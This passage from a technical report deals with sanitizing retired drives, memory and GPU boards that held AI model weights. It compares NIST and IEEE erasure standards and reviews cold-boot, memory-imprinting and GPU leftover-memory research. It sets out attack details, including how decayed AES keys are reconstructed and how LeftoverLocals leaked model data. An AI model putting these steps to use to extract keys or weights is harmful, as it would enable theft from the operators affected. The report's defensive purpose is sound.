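| Purge | The drive's own commands for overwriting, block erase or key destruction | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Potentially reusable |
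| Destroy | Melting or burning | The same laboratory, working on the remains | Unable to store data |

Hatfield's examples of laboratory techniques include electron microscopy, X-ray probing and fitting a different circuit board to a hard disk. SNIA's *Media Sanitization* adds removing flash chips from an SSD and reading them in a tester. An ordinary data-recovery company can use some of these techniques, so an operator that only clears an SSD is exposed to more people than the word "laboratory" suggests.

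Damaging a device doesn't always destroy the data on it. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of shooting a hole through a drive, which can leave readable data on the rest. IEEE 2883 treats shredding and pulverizing as obsolete because small fragments of modern media can hold a lot of data. NIST still lists both methods, but only for the least sensitive data.

Some of the definitions are still in dispute. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues listed several open questions, including how clear and purge differ, whether purge should still have to withstand advanced laboratory techniques, and whether degaussing is a way of purging or destroying. Hatfield puts degaussing in both groups, with precautions. According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, the final Revision 2 states that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique".

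### What Revision 2 changed

Chandramouli and Hibbard replace the old tables with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, National Security Agency (NSA) specifications, or a standard that the organization has approved itself. The last option gives companies a lot of freedom, since an in-house standard could be stricter than IEEE 2883 or much weaker.

Revision 2 focuses on running an organization-wide sanitization program. In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a written policy that sets a minimum sanitization grade for each class of data, and they recommend planning for disposal before buying equipment. They also assign duties to specific roles. For example, the owner of a computer system must make sure that repair contracts protect the data, and the owner of the information must make sure that someone supervises outside technicians. Morgan Stanley had sensible rules for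 destroying tapes, but nobody made sure that its movers followed them.

The revision also covers trust in manufacturers, since owners depend on them to implement erase commands properly. The draft advises organizations to decide what assurance they need, such as a guarantee, test results or a formal certification. It also advises them to ask which parts of the drive a command misses and whether anyone has tested the command. A manufacturer may not answer these questions, and the draft doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

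A server maker can't provide that assurance for drives it buys from others. Dell classes its wipe of NVMe drives as a purge, but explains that the server only issues the command and doesn't control what the drive does next.

Connolly, who writes for Blancco, says the final version also recommends purging rather than clearing when possible, and being cautious about cryptographic erase for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, because future computers might break the encryption. SNIA is less worried, since experts expect the usual 256-bit encryption to withstand quantum computers for decades. The risk seems small for model weights, which lose their value much faster.

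A more immediate concern is how much data a drive encrypts with one key. Chandramouli and colleagues report that a 2025 revision of the encryption standard used in most self-encrypting drives recommends a maximum of 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) per key and requires a maximum of 256 TiB. A 7.68 TB drive with a single media key would, when full, hold about seven times the recommended maximum. They warn that most self-encrypting drives may need changes.

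### IEEE 2883 by type of storage

IEEE 2883 was written mainly because earlier documents, including NIST's, offered only advice. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, argues that "claims of compliance are meaningless" without requirements that use the word "shall". The standard applies to every place on a device that holds, has held or could hold user data, including spare flash and areas retired after errors.

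Hatfield explains how it treats the main types of storage:

- **Hard disks:** An ordinary overwrite clears them. The Sanitize command's own overwrite purges them because it also covers areas the computer can't address. Degaussing works only if the magnetic field is strong enough for that disk, and newer disks need stronger fields.
- **SSDs:** Block erase or cryptographic erase purges them. Overwriting isn't suitable because it wears out the flash. Hatfield groups the NVMe Format command with simple overwriting, which may leave physical copies of the data behind.
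- **Memory chips and flash on circuit boards:** The standard covers DRAM, as well as flash on motherboards, plug-in cards and network adapters. A purge may not be available for all of these. Dell classes the erase commands for eMMC, a type of flash chip often soldered to boards, as only a clear.
- **Routers, switches and office machines:** The standard gives general guidance for devices with built-in storage.

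The 2022 edition of IEEE 2883 left out cloud storage, some newer kinds of hard disk, and encrypted storage whose keys are kept outside the device. The last exclusion matters to operators that encrypt checkpoints on the server. IEEE 2883 recognizes cryptographic erase only if the key exists solely on the drive, so destroying a key held on the server doesn't meet the standard. NIST's Revision 2 is more flexible about this.

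A companion document, IEEE 2883.1 (2025), advises on choosing between the three grades. Hatfield had already suggested considering who, if anyone, will reuse the device, how much harm a leak would do, and whether the owner has the right tools. Mild harm points to clear, moderate harm to purge, and severe harm to destruction.

A third document, P2883.2, will cover cloud and virtual storage and could help AI developers that rent storage. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Chandramouli and colleagues (the P marks an unfinished project). The working group was also revising IEEE 2883 itself and writing another standard, P3406, with requirements for how devices carry out a purge.

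### Checking a drive and testing a method

Chandramouli and Hibbard describe two checks on each erased device. Verification establishes whether the technique finished successfully. For an SSD, this usually means looking at the status message, any errors and the drive's health. For validation, someone decides whether the data is gone by considering whether the technique suited the device, whether qualified people carried it out, and whether any part of the drive was inaccessible. If they aren't satisfied, they have to repeat the erasure with another technique or a higher grade of sanitization.

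Both checks could have missed the San Diego drive that reported success but kept all its data. Even so, Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to sample a drive's contents after a clear or purge unless the organization requires it.

Hatfield, however, warns that a device's report of success doesn't prove that it erased anything. Hatfield typically recommends reading the whole device, though a sample may be adequate. SNIA describes a sample as random locations covering at least 5% of the addressable space. At 2 GB per second, reading 5% of a 7.68 TB drive takes about three minutes.

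Even the small sample would expose a drive that had kept everything. But it would miss a single small leftover file about 95% of the time, and it would miss all of 60 such files scattered at random about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Checking the sample takes only three minutes per drive and would catch a complete failure, so NIST's advice to skip it seems wrong for drives that held weights.

Reading a drive to check that it has been erased can also mislead. Suhler notes that some drives avoid the read errors that normally follow a block erase by returning fabricated data without reading the flash, so they would look clean whatever the flash contained.

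Finding out whether a method works requires testing it on sample drives and reading their chips directly, as Ontrack does. Suhler calls this compliance testing. An operator needs routine checks as well, because compliance testing can't show that a particular drive, which may have a fault or different firmware, carried out the command. Routine checks alone aren't enough because they can't show whether the command reaches the spare flash.

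NIST also recommends a certificate for each erased device. It should record the manufacturer, model and serial number, the grade and technique, the software tool and its version, and who verified the result and how. The final version of the guidance adds validation, according to Connolly. The draft's list omits the drive's firmware version, which an operator should add because a bug may affect only some firmware versions.

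To catch missing drives as well, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording each device when it arrives, when it leaves the place where staff last used it, and when it reaches the place where it will be sanitized.

### Who has to follow the standards

NIST wrote its guide for US federal agencies, which other federal rules require to have a sanitization program. The guide doesn't apply to national security systems without special approval. Following it is generally voluntary for private companies, including AI developers, though a customer could require it in a contract.

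IEEE 2883 is also voluntary, but other documents refer to it. Chandramouli and colleagues list the NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data-center SSDs, which both use IEEE 2883 to define a purge. A company that buys drives built to either specification can therefore expect a purge command that follows IEEE 2883, though it still has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly.

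Companies may also come across IEEE 2883 through ISO/IEC 27001, an international certification for managing information security. Its guidance on storage refers to ISO/IEC 27040, which refers to IEEE 2883 for erasing particular devices. Chandramouli and colleagues report that auditors now explicitly check storage.

Many organizations that cite NIST's guide aren't required to follow it, and some cite an old edition. UTHSC's *Data and Media Sanitization*, from a university health center in Tennessee, still gives guidance derived from Revision 1. A customer also learns little from a disposal contractor that advertises "NIST 800-88 erasure", because even a factory reset can count as a clear. A contract should specify the grade, the technique and the standard that defines the technique.

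### The cost of moving the details to IEEE

NIST's guide is free, but IEEE sells its standards. One reseller charges about $66 for the 29-page PDF of IEEE's 2025 recommended practice. Blancco's *IEEE 2883.1-2025 Explained* says "lengthy paywalled documents" are part of what makes compliance confusing. Nobody seems to have published a formal objection to NIST's decision, and NIST doesn't appear to have responded to the point about cost.

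The price would be negligible for an AI developer, but it matters more to small recyclers and to outsiders who want to check what a contractor's claim of compliance means.

NIST said it removed the tables to make the guide last longer. That is a good reason, since storage changed during the almost 11 years that Revision 1 was in force. Updates from IEEE may come more slowly than readers hope. Hatfield argued in 2022 that IEEE could revise a standard within a year if necessary, but the revision of IEEE 2883 was still in progress more than three years after the standard came out.

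Engineers from drive makers, including Hatfield of Seagate and Suhler of Kioxia, also have a large part in writing the IEEE standard. They know much better than most people what a drive can do, but they are helping to set the rules for their employers' products. An independent testing program would reduce this concern.

### A working drive that held checkpoints

An operator retiring a working 7.68 TB NVMe drive first has to decide whether the contents are of low, moderate or high sensitivity. NIST's draft doesn't mention model weights, so the developer has to judge for itself, and would presumably rate its best current model as high.

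One sentence in the draft could mislead readers. It exempts unclassified media from sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and hold no personal or official-use information. Taken literally, this would exempt a drive holding unpublished weights. Elsewhere, Chandramouli and Hibbard set a better test, under which an owner should skip sanitization only if disclosure would not harm the organization's work or assets or cause financial loss. A drive that had only ever held openly published weights might meet this test.

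The draft calls for a review of each system's category at least every three years, or after a significant change. A model can lose most of its value much sooner, so the operator should review the category again when it retires the drive.

If the drive will stay in the company, the operator should purge it with the Sanitize command, using block erase, cryptographic erase or both, then check the result and record it. The Format command isn't enough under IEEE 2883. If the drive doesn't support Sanitize, the operator may have to destroy it.

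The standards are less helpful if the operator wants to sell the drive. Connolly reports that the final NIST guide allows a purge for data of low or moderate sensitivity but advises destroying the drive if it holds highly sensitive data and will leave the organization. SNIA argues that owners should generally destroy a drive only if they can't purge it or if the verification fails.

By definition, a successful purge makes recovering the data infeasible even in a laboratory, so destroying the drive helps only if the purge failed without anyone noticing. Public testing of NVMe drives is too limited to rule that out. For the current weights of a leading model, destroying the drive is worth losing its resale price. For an old model, or for checkpoints that the server had encrypted from the start, a verified purge seems good enough.

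### The same drive after it stops responding

A dead drive can't carry out a clear or purge, so both standards normally call for the owner to destroy it. However, NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2 may allow the operator to treat the data as sanitized if every checkpoint on the drive was encrypted server-side and the operator has destroyed all copies of the key. IEEE 2883 doesn't cover this case.

Chandramouli and Hibbard class a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the organization's control, because it won't come back. An operator that follows their advice for highly sensitive data can't send the drive to the manufacturer unsanitized, so it has to buy a new one or have a contract that lets it keep failed drives. Neither standard covers how to weigh that cost, but an SSD is very cheap compared with a leading AI model.

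Hatfield mentions equipment likely to fail soon as a problem for sanitization. An operator that monitors its drives can often avoid this problem by moving the data off a drive and purging it at the first signs of trouble, while the drive still accepts commands.

### An accelerator board going back for repair

The standards are least helpful for accelerator boards, because a board contains several kinds of memory and its owner may not know about all of them. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility, and note that different kinds of memory in one product may need different sanitization methods.

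The board's flash chips keep their contents without power, but they mostly hold firmware and settings. A factory reset of a working board may count as a clear if nobody can then retrieve the old data through the normal interface. The manufacturer may not offer a way to purge these chips. Destroying a board worth thousands of dollars would be hard to justify if its flash never held weights or keys, but the owner needs the manufacturer to confirm that.

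The rules also depend on the repair contract. NIST treats a board as still under the owner's control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data, or if the repairer works on site under the owner's supervision. If the vendor keeps the board and sends a different one, the original has left the owner's control, though the same people may be able to read the same data in either case. A confidentiality clause gives the owner grounds to sue a dishonest technician, but it doesn't prevent the technician from reading the data.

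The high-bandwidth memory did hold weights, but it loses them after the power is cut. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise most organizations to concentrate on memory that keeps data without power. Hatfield, however, lists powering off a device among the things that don't count as sanitization, without explaining how this applies to DRAM. If the board works, the operator can overwrite the memory before removing it. If it doesn't, the operator has to rely on the contents fading, and neither Hatfield nor the NIST draft gives a time after which the operator can assume the weights are gone.

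## The cold-boot experiments and how long memory keeps data without power

The NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) allows owners to treat DRAM as erased after 60 minutes without power. Experiments suggest this is far longer than necessary at room temperature. But someone who chills the memory before cutting the power can preserve its contents, and a chip that holds the same data for months may keep a faint trace that an hour without power won't remove.

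### How DRAM loses its data

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, which is either charged or not. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to restore it, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds, which is called refreshing. When the power goes off, refreshing stops and each cell drifts to its ground state, which is a 0 or a 1 depending on how the manufacturer wired it.

Manufacturers choose a short refresh interval because even rare errors would cause trouble in normal use. Most cells can hold their data for much longer, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023), and the leakage slows greatly as the temperature drops. In a 1978 experiment, a DRAM chip cooled with liquid nitrogen kept all its data for a week without being refreshed.

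### The 2008 experiments

In 2008, many security experts still assumed that memory went blank almost as soon as the power went off. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested this in *Lest We Remember* (2008) on six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled part of the memory with a known pattern, cut the power for a while and counted the wrong bits. Completely decayed memory has about 50% of its bits wrong, because the rest match the pattern by chance.

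At normal operating temperatures (25.5 to 44.1°C), the machine whose memory decayed fastest lost all its data in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. In each machine, few bits decayed at first, and then most decayed quickly.

The researchers then used cheap cooling spray to bring the memory of four machines down to about −50°C before cutting the power. This made an enormous difference:

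| Memory (year of computer) | Time without power | Wrong bits at operating temperature | Wrong bits at −50°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDRAM (1999) | 5 minutes | 50% | 0.000095% |
| DDR (2001) | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| DDR (2003) | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| DDR2 (2006) | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

The newest memory was the worst at keeping data, probably because its cells were packed more densely. But all four machines would have kept 99.9% of their bits for a minute. The team also put a module from the 1999 computer in liquid nitrogen for an hour, and only 0.17% of the bits in the test area were wrong afterward.

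In a cold boot attack, someone restarts a computer, or moves its memory to another one, and reads the data before it decays. Halderman and colleagues used this to recover the keys of several disk-encryption products, including BitLocker. If BitLocker was set up to get its key from the TPM without a password, the attack worked even on a computer that was off when it was stolen, because switching it on loaded the key into memory. A server that unlocks its drives automatically may have the same weakness, in which case a buyer could recover the key without logging in.

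### Why a key is easier to repair than weights

Suppose 1% of the bits copied from memory are wrong and the errors are independent. An 8-bit weight is intact only if all eight bits are correct, which happens about 92.3% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923). The other 7.7% of weights change, which is about 77 billion weights in a model with a trillion parameters.

Some of the changes would be tiny, but an error in the top bit changes a weight stored as an integer by half its possible range. About 10 billion weights would have that error. The model would probably be useless without repair, though none of these experiments involved running a damaged model.

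A 256-bit key would probably be damaged too, since it has a 92% chance of at least one wrong bit. One wrong bit makes the key useless, but a thief can often repair it because encryption software usually expands the key into a longer set of values and keeps them all in memory to save time. These values depend on each other in a known way, so the thief can use the correct ones to find and fix the wrong ones.

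Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, within a few seconds when 10% of the bits had decayed. At 30%, they recovered about half the keys within 30 seconds. A thief can check a reconstructed key against the values AES expands from it, so they don't need an encrypted file to test it on. The researchers also reconstructed 2048-bit RSA keys, which servers use to prove their identity, in a median time of 4.5 seconds with 4% decay and 2.5 minutes with 6%.

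Weights don't have this built-in check. A thief might still be able to repair some of the damage, because the errors follow patterns. In an area where cells decay to 0, almost every 1 is still correct, so only the 0s are in doubt. Cells also tend to fail in the same order each time, which a thief could learn by testing the module.

Server memory normally has error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair errors. Halderman and colleagues pointed out that this could help an attacker. ECC typically corrects one wrong bit in each group of 64 data bits. It would fix almost all the errors if 0.01% of the bits were wrong, but if 1% were wrong, about one group in six would have too many errors to correct.

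### Newer memory

The memory in those computers is now obsolete. In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot* (2017), Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues tested the next two generations of memory, using five DDR3 modules and two DDR4 modules. At normal temperatures, the modules lost a significant fraction of their data within three seconds. When the team cooled them to about −25°C and moved them to another computer in roughly five seconds, the modules kept 90 to 99% of their data. If keeping 90% means that 10% of the bits were wrong, about 57% of 8-bit weights would have changed.

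The most recent measurements are in *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025), for which the firmware company 3mdeb tested six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules at about 18°C. Most lost nearly all their data within about three seconds without power, and the three desktop DDR5 modules lost it immediately. The exception was a 4 GB Kingston DDR4 module. Only 6% of its bits had changed after 20 seconds, and its data took two minutes to decay completely. An 8 GB module from the same product line lost its data almost at once.

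An owner can't tell from the brand or generation how quickly a memory module will lose its data after shutdown. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes after shutdown before leaving a computer unattended. 3mdeb ran each test only once and didn't cool any of the modules. There doesn't seem to be a published test of cooled DDR5.

3mdeb also couldn't get useful results from ECC memory, the kind most servers use, because the firmware overwrites it at startup. This protects the data if someone restarts the server, but Halderman and colleagues noted that an attacker could move the modules to a machine that doesn't overwrite them.

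Most recent processors scramble data by combining it with a pseudo-random pattern before writing it to memory. Engineers introduced scrambling to reduce electrical noise. It also makes cold boot attacks harder, but it isn't strong encryption. *Lest we forget* (Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling, 2016) describes how to reverse the scrambling on DDR3 using at most 50 bytes of known data. Intel used many more patterns for DDR4, but Yitbarek and colleagues still recovered a disk-encryption key from DDR4 memory. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) cites research showing that newer modules are less vulnerable than DDR2 when someone moves them to another computer, but it also describes scrambling as an ineffective defense.

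Real memory encryption protects data much better. The processor generates a key at startup and encrypts everything it sends to memory, so a stolen module is unreadable however cold it is. Yitbarek and colleagues calculated that encryption needn't slow memory down. Intel and AMD have since built it into some of their processors, and 3mdeb had to use firmware with Intel's version disabled to run its desktop DDR5 tests. A processor may support encryption without using it, so an operator should check that it is switched on.

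Memory could also erase itself when the power goes off or comes back on. *Simultaneous Many-Row Activation in Off-the-Shelf DRAM Chips* (2024) found that ordinary DRAM chips can overwrite many rows at once, which would make the erasure fast. However, a thief could avoid a startup wipe by putting the module in a computer that doesn't perform one.

HBM is harder to steal data from because nobody can unplug it from the accelerator. But soldering memory in place doesn't fully protect it. The REcon conference talk *Ice Ice Baby* describes a robot costing less than $1,000 that freezes soldered memory chips and reads them. The security company Red Balloon used it on a Siemens industrial controller and a Cisco desk phone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot Steals RAM Data by Freezing Chips in Chilling Cybersecurity Demo*. The robot presses each chip into a test socket, which presumably wouldn't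 work for HBM because its stacks are sealed inside the accelerator's package. None of these studies measured how quickly HBM loses data after a sudden power cut, but it's probably fast because HBM runs hot.

### Traces that outlast the charge

Cold boot attacks depend on charge that hasn't leaked away yet. Imprinting is a different effect, in which a circuit's transistors or wiring can change slightly after holding the same value for a long time. This change may remain after the data is gone and the power is off.

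*Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) describes two main ways data can leave traces in a chip. Fast-moving electrons can get trapped in a transistor's insulation and change the voltage at which the transistor switches. A strong current can also push metal atoms along a wire, which matters mainly in chips that process the same data over and over, such as encryption hardware.

The best evidence Gutmann gives is for SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. SRAM holds each bit in a loop of transistors, so it needs power but no refreshing. In one set of tests, its electrical behavior changed measurably after 100 to 500 seconds of stress. The time it took to return to normal depended heavily on temperature:

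- about an hour and a half at 75°C;
- three days at 50°C;
- nearly two months at 20°C;
- about three years at 0°C.

A measurable change doesn't mean someone can read the old data. But in the 1980s, the master keys in one device for checking bank PINs were almost intact when someone switched it back on. Gutmann thought newer SRAM was less likely to show such an obvious imprint.

*Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) explains how old data might be recovered from newer chips. When SRAM powers up, each cell settles on a 0 or a 1, and years of holding one value make it more likely to settle on the opposite. Comparing a cell's startup values before and after use can therefore reveal what it held. Many cells start up the same way both times, so the comparison doesn't show what they held. A buyer of retired hardware also wouldn't normally have the startup values from when the chip was new.

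More recent experiments used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange. Cloud companies rent them out and wipe them between customers. In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) held random values on 64 wires of an Amazon cloud FPGA for 200 hours and then removed the design. Over the next 25 hours, they measured tiny changes in how fast signals traveled along the same wires. Wires that had held a 1 recovered differently from those that had held a 0, so the team could tell them apart without measuring the chip beforehand.

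Drewes and colleagues name neural-network weights as a possible target because some FPGA designs keep weights in fixed places. But the attacker has to know exactly where the data was and rent the same chip soon after the victim gives it up. The effect was also much weaker on Amazon's chips, which may have been several years old, than on a new chip in the laboratory. On the longest wires, the timing difference was up to 2 trillionths of a second on Amazon's chips and 10 to 11 trillionths on the laboratory chip.

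An earlier experiment by Zick and colleagues, which Drewes and colleagues describe, is closer to the case of a retired part. Zick's team held data in an FPGA's SRAM for 922 hours at high temperature, then left the chip unpowered for several weeks. They could still recover the data, but the measurement required a very precise external clock.

### Whether weights could leave a trace in HBM

A server that runs a finished model may keep the same weights at the same memory addresses for months at high temperature, which encourages imprinting. Training carries less risk because the weights change at every step.

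None of these studies measured imprinting in HBM, so it is not known whether months of use leave a readable trace. The stress tests on ordinary DRAM that Gutmann cites examined circuits shared by many cells, not the individual cells. Another study Gutmann cites found that the signal from a memory cell could shift by several hundred millivolts within minutes, so a readable trace is plausible.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could recover a model this way. DRAM keeps its data in capacitors, and Gutmann considered their properties too stable to reveal old contents. The transistors connected to them might change, but to read the 180 GB on one B200 GPU, a thief would need to detect a very small difference in each of about 1.4 trillion cells. Drewes and colleagues read only 64 wires, chosen in advance. An imperfect reading would also leave most weights wrong, as with the traces in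 erased flash chips.

A key seems a more realistic target. It is only a few hundred bits long, it may sit in the same SRAM cells for months, and a thief can try to correct errors in the recovered bits. Gutmann suggests inverting a key's bits every minute so that no cell holds the same value for long. That requires special software, but an operator can easily replace its keys from time to time. The operator could also fill the memory of a working part with changing random data for a while before releasing it. Drewes and colleagues suggest something similar for FPGAs, though nobody seems to have tested whether it helps with HBM.

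### The one-hour rule

The NSA's rule covers DRAM, SRAM and FPGAs that lose their settings without power. The owner has to remove every source of power, including backup batteries. The manual also advises holding down the power button after unplugging the equipment, to drain any charge left in its capacitors. The NSA wrote the rule for its own staff and contractors, but NIST's guide lets other organizations adopt NSA specifications, so an AI company could put it in its own policy.

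At room temperature, an hour without power is 30 times as long as the slowest module in 3mdeb's tests took to lose its data, and about 100 times as long as the slowest computer took in 2008. But the rule doesn't specify a temperature, and the module in liquid nitrogen still had more than 99.8% of its bits right after an hour without power.

The rule also fits poorly with the research on imprinting. The NSA defines sanitization as preventing recovery by "any known technique or analysis", yet Zick's team recovered data from an FPGA after weeks without power. The agency may consider such attacks too difficult to matter in practice, but it doesn't explain this in the manual. That would be a reasonable judgment for most AI companies, but an owner who expects an intelligence service to examine its old parts might want to destroy any chip that held an important key for years.

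Removing every source of power is easy to get wrong, because a server that is off but still plugged in usually keeps some of its chips powered. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that exploits this kind of partial shutdown. Modern chips have several power supplies, and an attacker who keeps the right one on can preserve the SRAM's data without cooling. Extreme cold can also preserve data on a chip, and *Chypothermia* (2026) proposes a way to read that data without running software on the chip.

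### Days in transit, or minutes after removal

A memory module that spends several days in the mail will have lost its data long before it arrives. A thief who intercepts the package can't recover the data by cooling the module, because cold only preserves what is still there. To keep the data for the whole journey, someone would have to chill the module before removing it and keep it extremely cold, probably with liquid nitrogen. Winter weather shouldn't matter if the module has already spent an hour indoors without power. Cold weather could slow the fading of an imprint, but that is a much smaller risk.

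The risk is higher when a technician swaps a part on site and leaves within minutes, but a module removed at room temperature will usually have lost its data by then. To steal the data, the technician would have to cool the module while the server was still running, then either read it quickly in another machine or keep it cold. A colleague watching the repair would probably notice. Someone with that much access to a running server might also have easier ways to copy the weights.

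As a precaution, staff can keep every removed part at room temperature for an hour before letting anyone take it. This costs almost nothing, but the support contract has to allow for it, since an engineer may expect to leave with the old part straight away. For a whole server, staff should unplug it and remove its batteries before the hour starts.

Staff also need to check what kind of memory they are removing. Yitbarek and colleagues warned that some non-volatile modules fit the same slots as ordinary DDR4. These modules keep their data without power, so a thief wouldn't need to cool them. The NSA's rule excludes non-volatile memory for the same reason. A technician who treats such a module as ordinary DRAM could send it back to the vendor with its data intact.

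## What a GPU board keeps after use

A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. But a GPU can pass to a new user while it still has power, for example when a cloud company assigns it to another customer or an engineer tests it inside a live server. The new user may then be able to read data the previous one left in memory. An unplugged board is a smaller risk, because its chips that keep data without power are very unlikely to hold weights. Owners have trouble confirming this, because there doesn't seem to be a public list of the memories on any of Nvidia's current data-center GPUs.

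### Data that other programs left behind

On an ordinary processor (CPU), the operating system stops a program from reading what another program left in memory. GPUs manage their own memory, and for years many offered no such protection. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) concludes that this made GPUs more vulnerable than CPUs to leaks of leftover data.

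Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, showed that an attacker using an account with no special privileges could recover data that Google Chrome, Adobe Reader, Matlab and the image editor GIMP had left in GPU memory. The data they recovered from Chrome included web addresses, an account name and the titles of emails.

The method also worked on virtual machines. A cloud company often gives a customer's virtual machine a whole GPU. When the customer shuts the virtual machine down, the physical server stays on, so the GPU keeps its power and its data. Zhou and colleagues point out that the next customer could then copy the GPU's memory. If the first customer was running an AI model, that memory could contain the model's weights.

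Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUBreach* that an Nvidia workstation card with a newer driver filled freed memory with zeros. Zeroing protects only data a program has finished with, and they still leaked a language model's weights from the card while the model was running.

### LeftoverLocals

Each processing unit in a GPU also has a small, fast memory called local memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw that let one program read what another had left there. The security company tested 11 devices from seven vendors by having one program write a known value to local memory and a second program look for it.

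| Vendor | Did its GPUs leak? | Situation in January 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD | Yes | Still affected, and considering fixes |
| Apple | Yes | Fixed in its A17 and M3 chips, but not in an M2 laptop |
| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Not in this test, but Google saw leaks on other models | Fix released in December 2023 |
| Nvidia | No | Confirmed that its devices weren't affected |
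| Arm | No | Confirmed that its devices weren't affected |
| Intel | No | Didn't respond |

Earlier research had found similar leaks on Nvidia's GPUs, and Trail of Bits suggests that this may be why Nvidia's newer ones passed.

The largest leak was on AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT graphics card. Its 84 processing units have 64 KB of local memory each, about 5.5 MB in total, and nearly all of that could leak each time the GPU ran a program. The researchers used a language model with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers. At 5.5 MB per layer, each query leaked about 181 MB.

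About 80 MB of that was weights, less than 2% of the model. Trail of Bits didn't try to collect the rest, reasoning that 80 MB was enough to recognize a public model, which an attacker could download. The attacker would then need only the inputs to the model's last layer, which take up about 4 KB and fit in local memory. By repeating the last layer's calculation on these inputs, the researchers reconstructed the chatbot's answers with only a few errors. To make this work, they had replaced part of the chatbot software with their own code, which they considered more typical of how programmers use GPUs.

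This is much less of a threat to a secret model, because an attacker can't download the missing 98% and can't reconstruct the answers without it. The attacker also needs to run a program on the same GPU while the victim is using it, and Trail of Bits thought cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs between customers in a way that allowed this.

The flaw is more useful as a warning about vague promises to clear memory. One driver for AMD's GPUs wiped local memory after each program, but it used a separate program to do so, and an attacker's program could run before the wipe. An operator that asks a cloud company whether it clears its GPUs should also ask which memories it clears and when.

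### What confidential computing promises

Without special protection, anyone with full control of a server's software can read its GPUs' memory. Nvidia's H100 and later data-center GPUs have a mode called confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret even from the company that runs the server. In this mode, the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the CPU.

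*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) studied this mode on an H100. The mode is meant to withstand attackers who can physically access the server, replace the GPU's firmware, or remove the GPU and plug it in again, all of which a repair engineer could do.

In confidential computing, the GPU and its driver set up new encryption keys each time they start a session. If the driver stops, those keys are lost, and the GPU must reset before new ones can be set up. Nvidia designed this reset to clear the main memory, the SRAM and the registers (which hold numbers during a calculation), so an engineer who restarts the software should find them empty. Operators that don't use confidential computing should ask Nvidia whether an ordinary reset clears as much.

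The protection doesn't cover someone who opens the GPU's package and probes the high-bandwidth memory directly, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. They also found that most of the system is closed to outsiders, so an owner mostly has to rely on Nvidia's account of what a reset clears. On their test server, the mode worked with only one 80 GB GPU at a time, which has far too little memory for a trillion-parameter model.

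The weights in an H100's memory aren't encrypted, even in confidential mode. It is less clear whether this is true of the next generation, Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia added memory encryption to the B100, a Blackwell GPU, but no cloud company was offering it in confidential mode, so the researchers couldn't evaluate it. *CloakLM* (2026) says the weights are unencrypted in both generations because encryption would slow down every memory access. *CloakLM* is more recent and gives a reason, but neither paper reports a test of Blackwell's memory. An operator that needs to know could ask Nvidia for a written answer.

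Encryption would help only against someone who can get at the memory's contents before they fade. They would fade before a mailed board arrived, so the disagreement over encryption hardly matters in that case.

### GPUs that change hands while running

A developer that rents GPUs can fill their memory with random data before giving them back. It can't do this if the server has crashed or the cloud company has already cut off its access, so it also needs the cloud company to reset the GPUs or switch them off between customers.

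Repairs are harder to plan for. When a program crashes, the driver normally frees its memory, but if the GPU itself has stopped responding, the driver may not be able to clear anything. The weights could then still be in the GPU's memory when a repair engineer arrives. An engineer who logs in as an administrator might be able to read them, unless the GPU is in confidential mode.

The simplest precaution is to shut the server down and unplug it before the engineer starts work. Restarting it isn't enough, because the GPU may keep its power throughout. Staff should also disconnect the server from the storage system that holds the weights. A server that runs a model for customers may load the weights whenever it starts, so an engineer who switched it on while it was still connected could have a full copy in memory a few minutes later.

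Some faults disappear when the power goes off, so the engineer may need to see the GPU while it is still failing. In that case the operator's own staff can run the diagnostic tools and pass on the results. They need to check the files they send, because Nvidia's debugging tools can save the contents of GPU memory to a file after a crash. That file could hold the GPU's whole share of the weights, and it would remain after the contents of the memory had faded.

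### What stays on an unplugged board

A GPU board has several small memories that don't need power:

- **Firmware flash** holds the code that starts the GPU.
- **A settings chip** on the H100 records whether confidential computing is on, according to Gu and colleagues.
- **Error records** list areas of memory that have failed, so that the GPU can go on avoiding them after a restart. They contain locations and error counts, not the data that was stored there.
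- **Fuses** inside the GPU hold a secret key that identifies it.
- **A management controller** may be present on a larger board that carries several GPUs. It could keep logs and perhaps some network settings.

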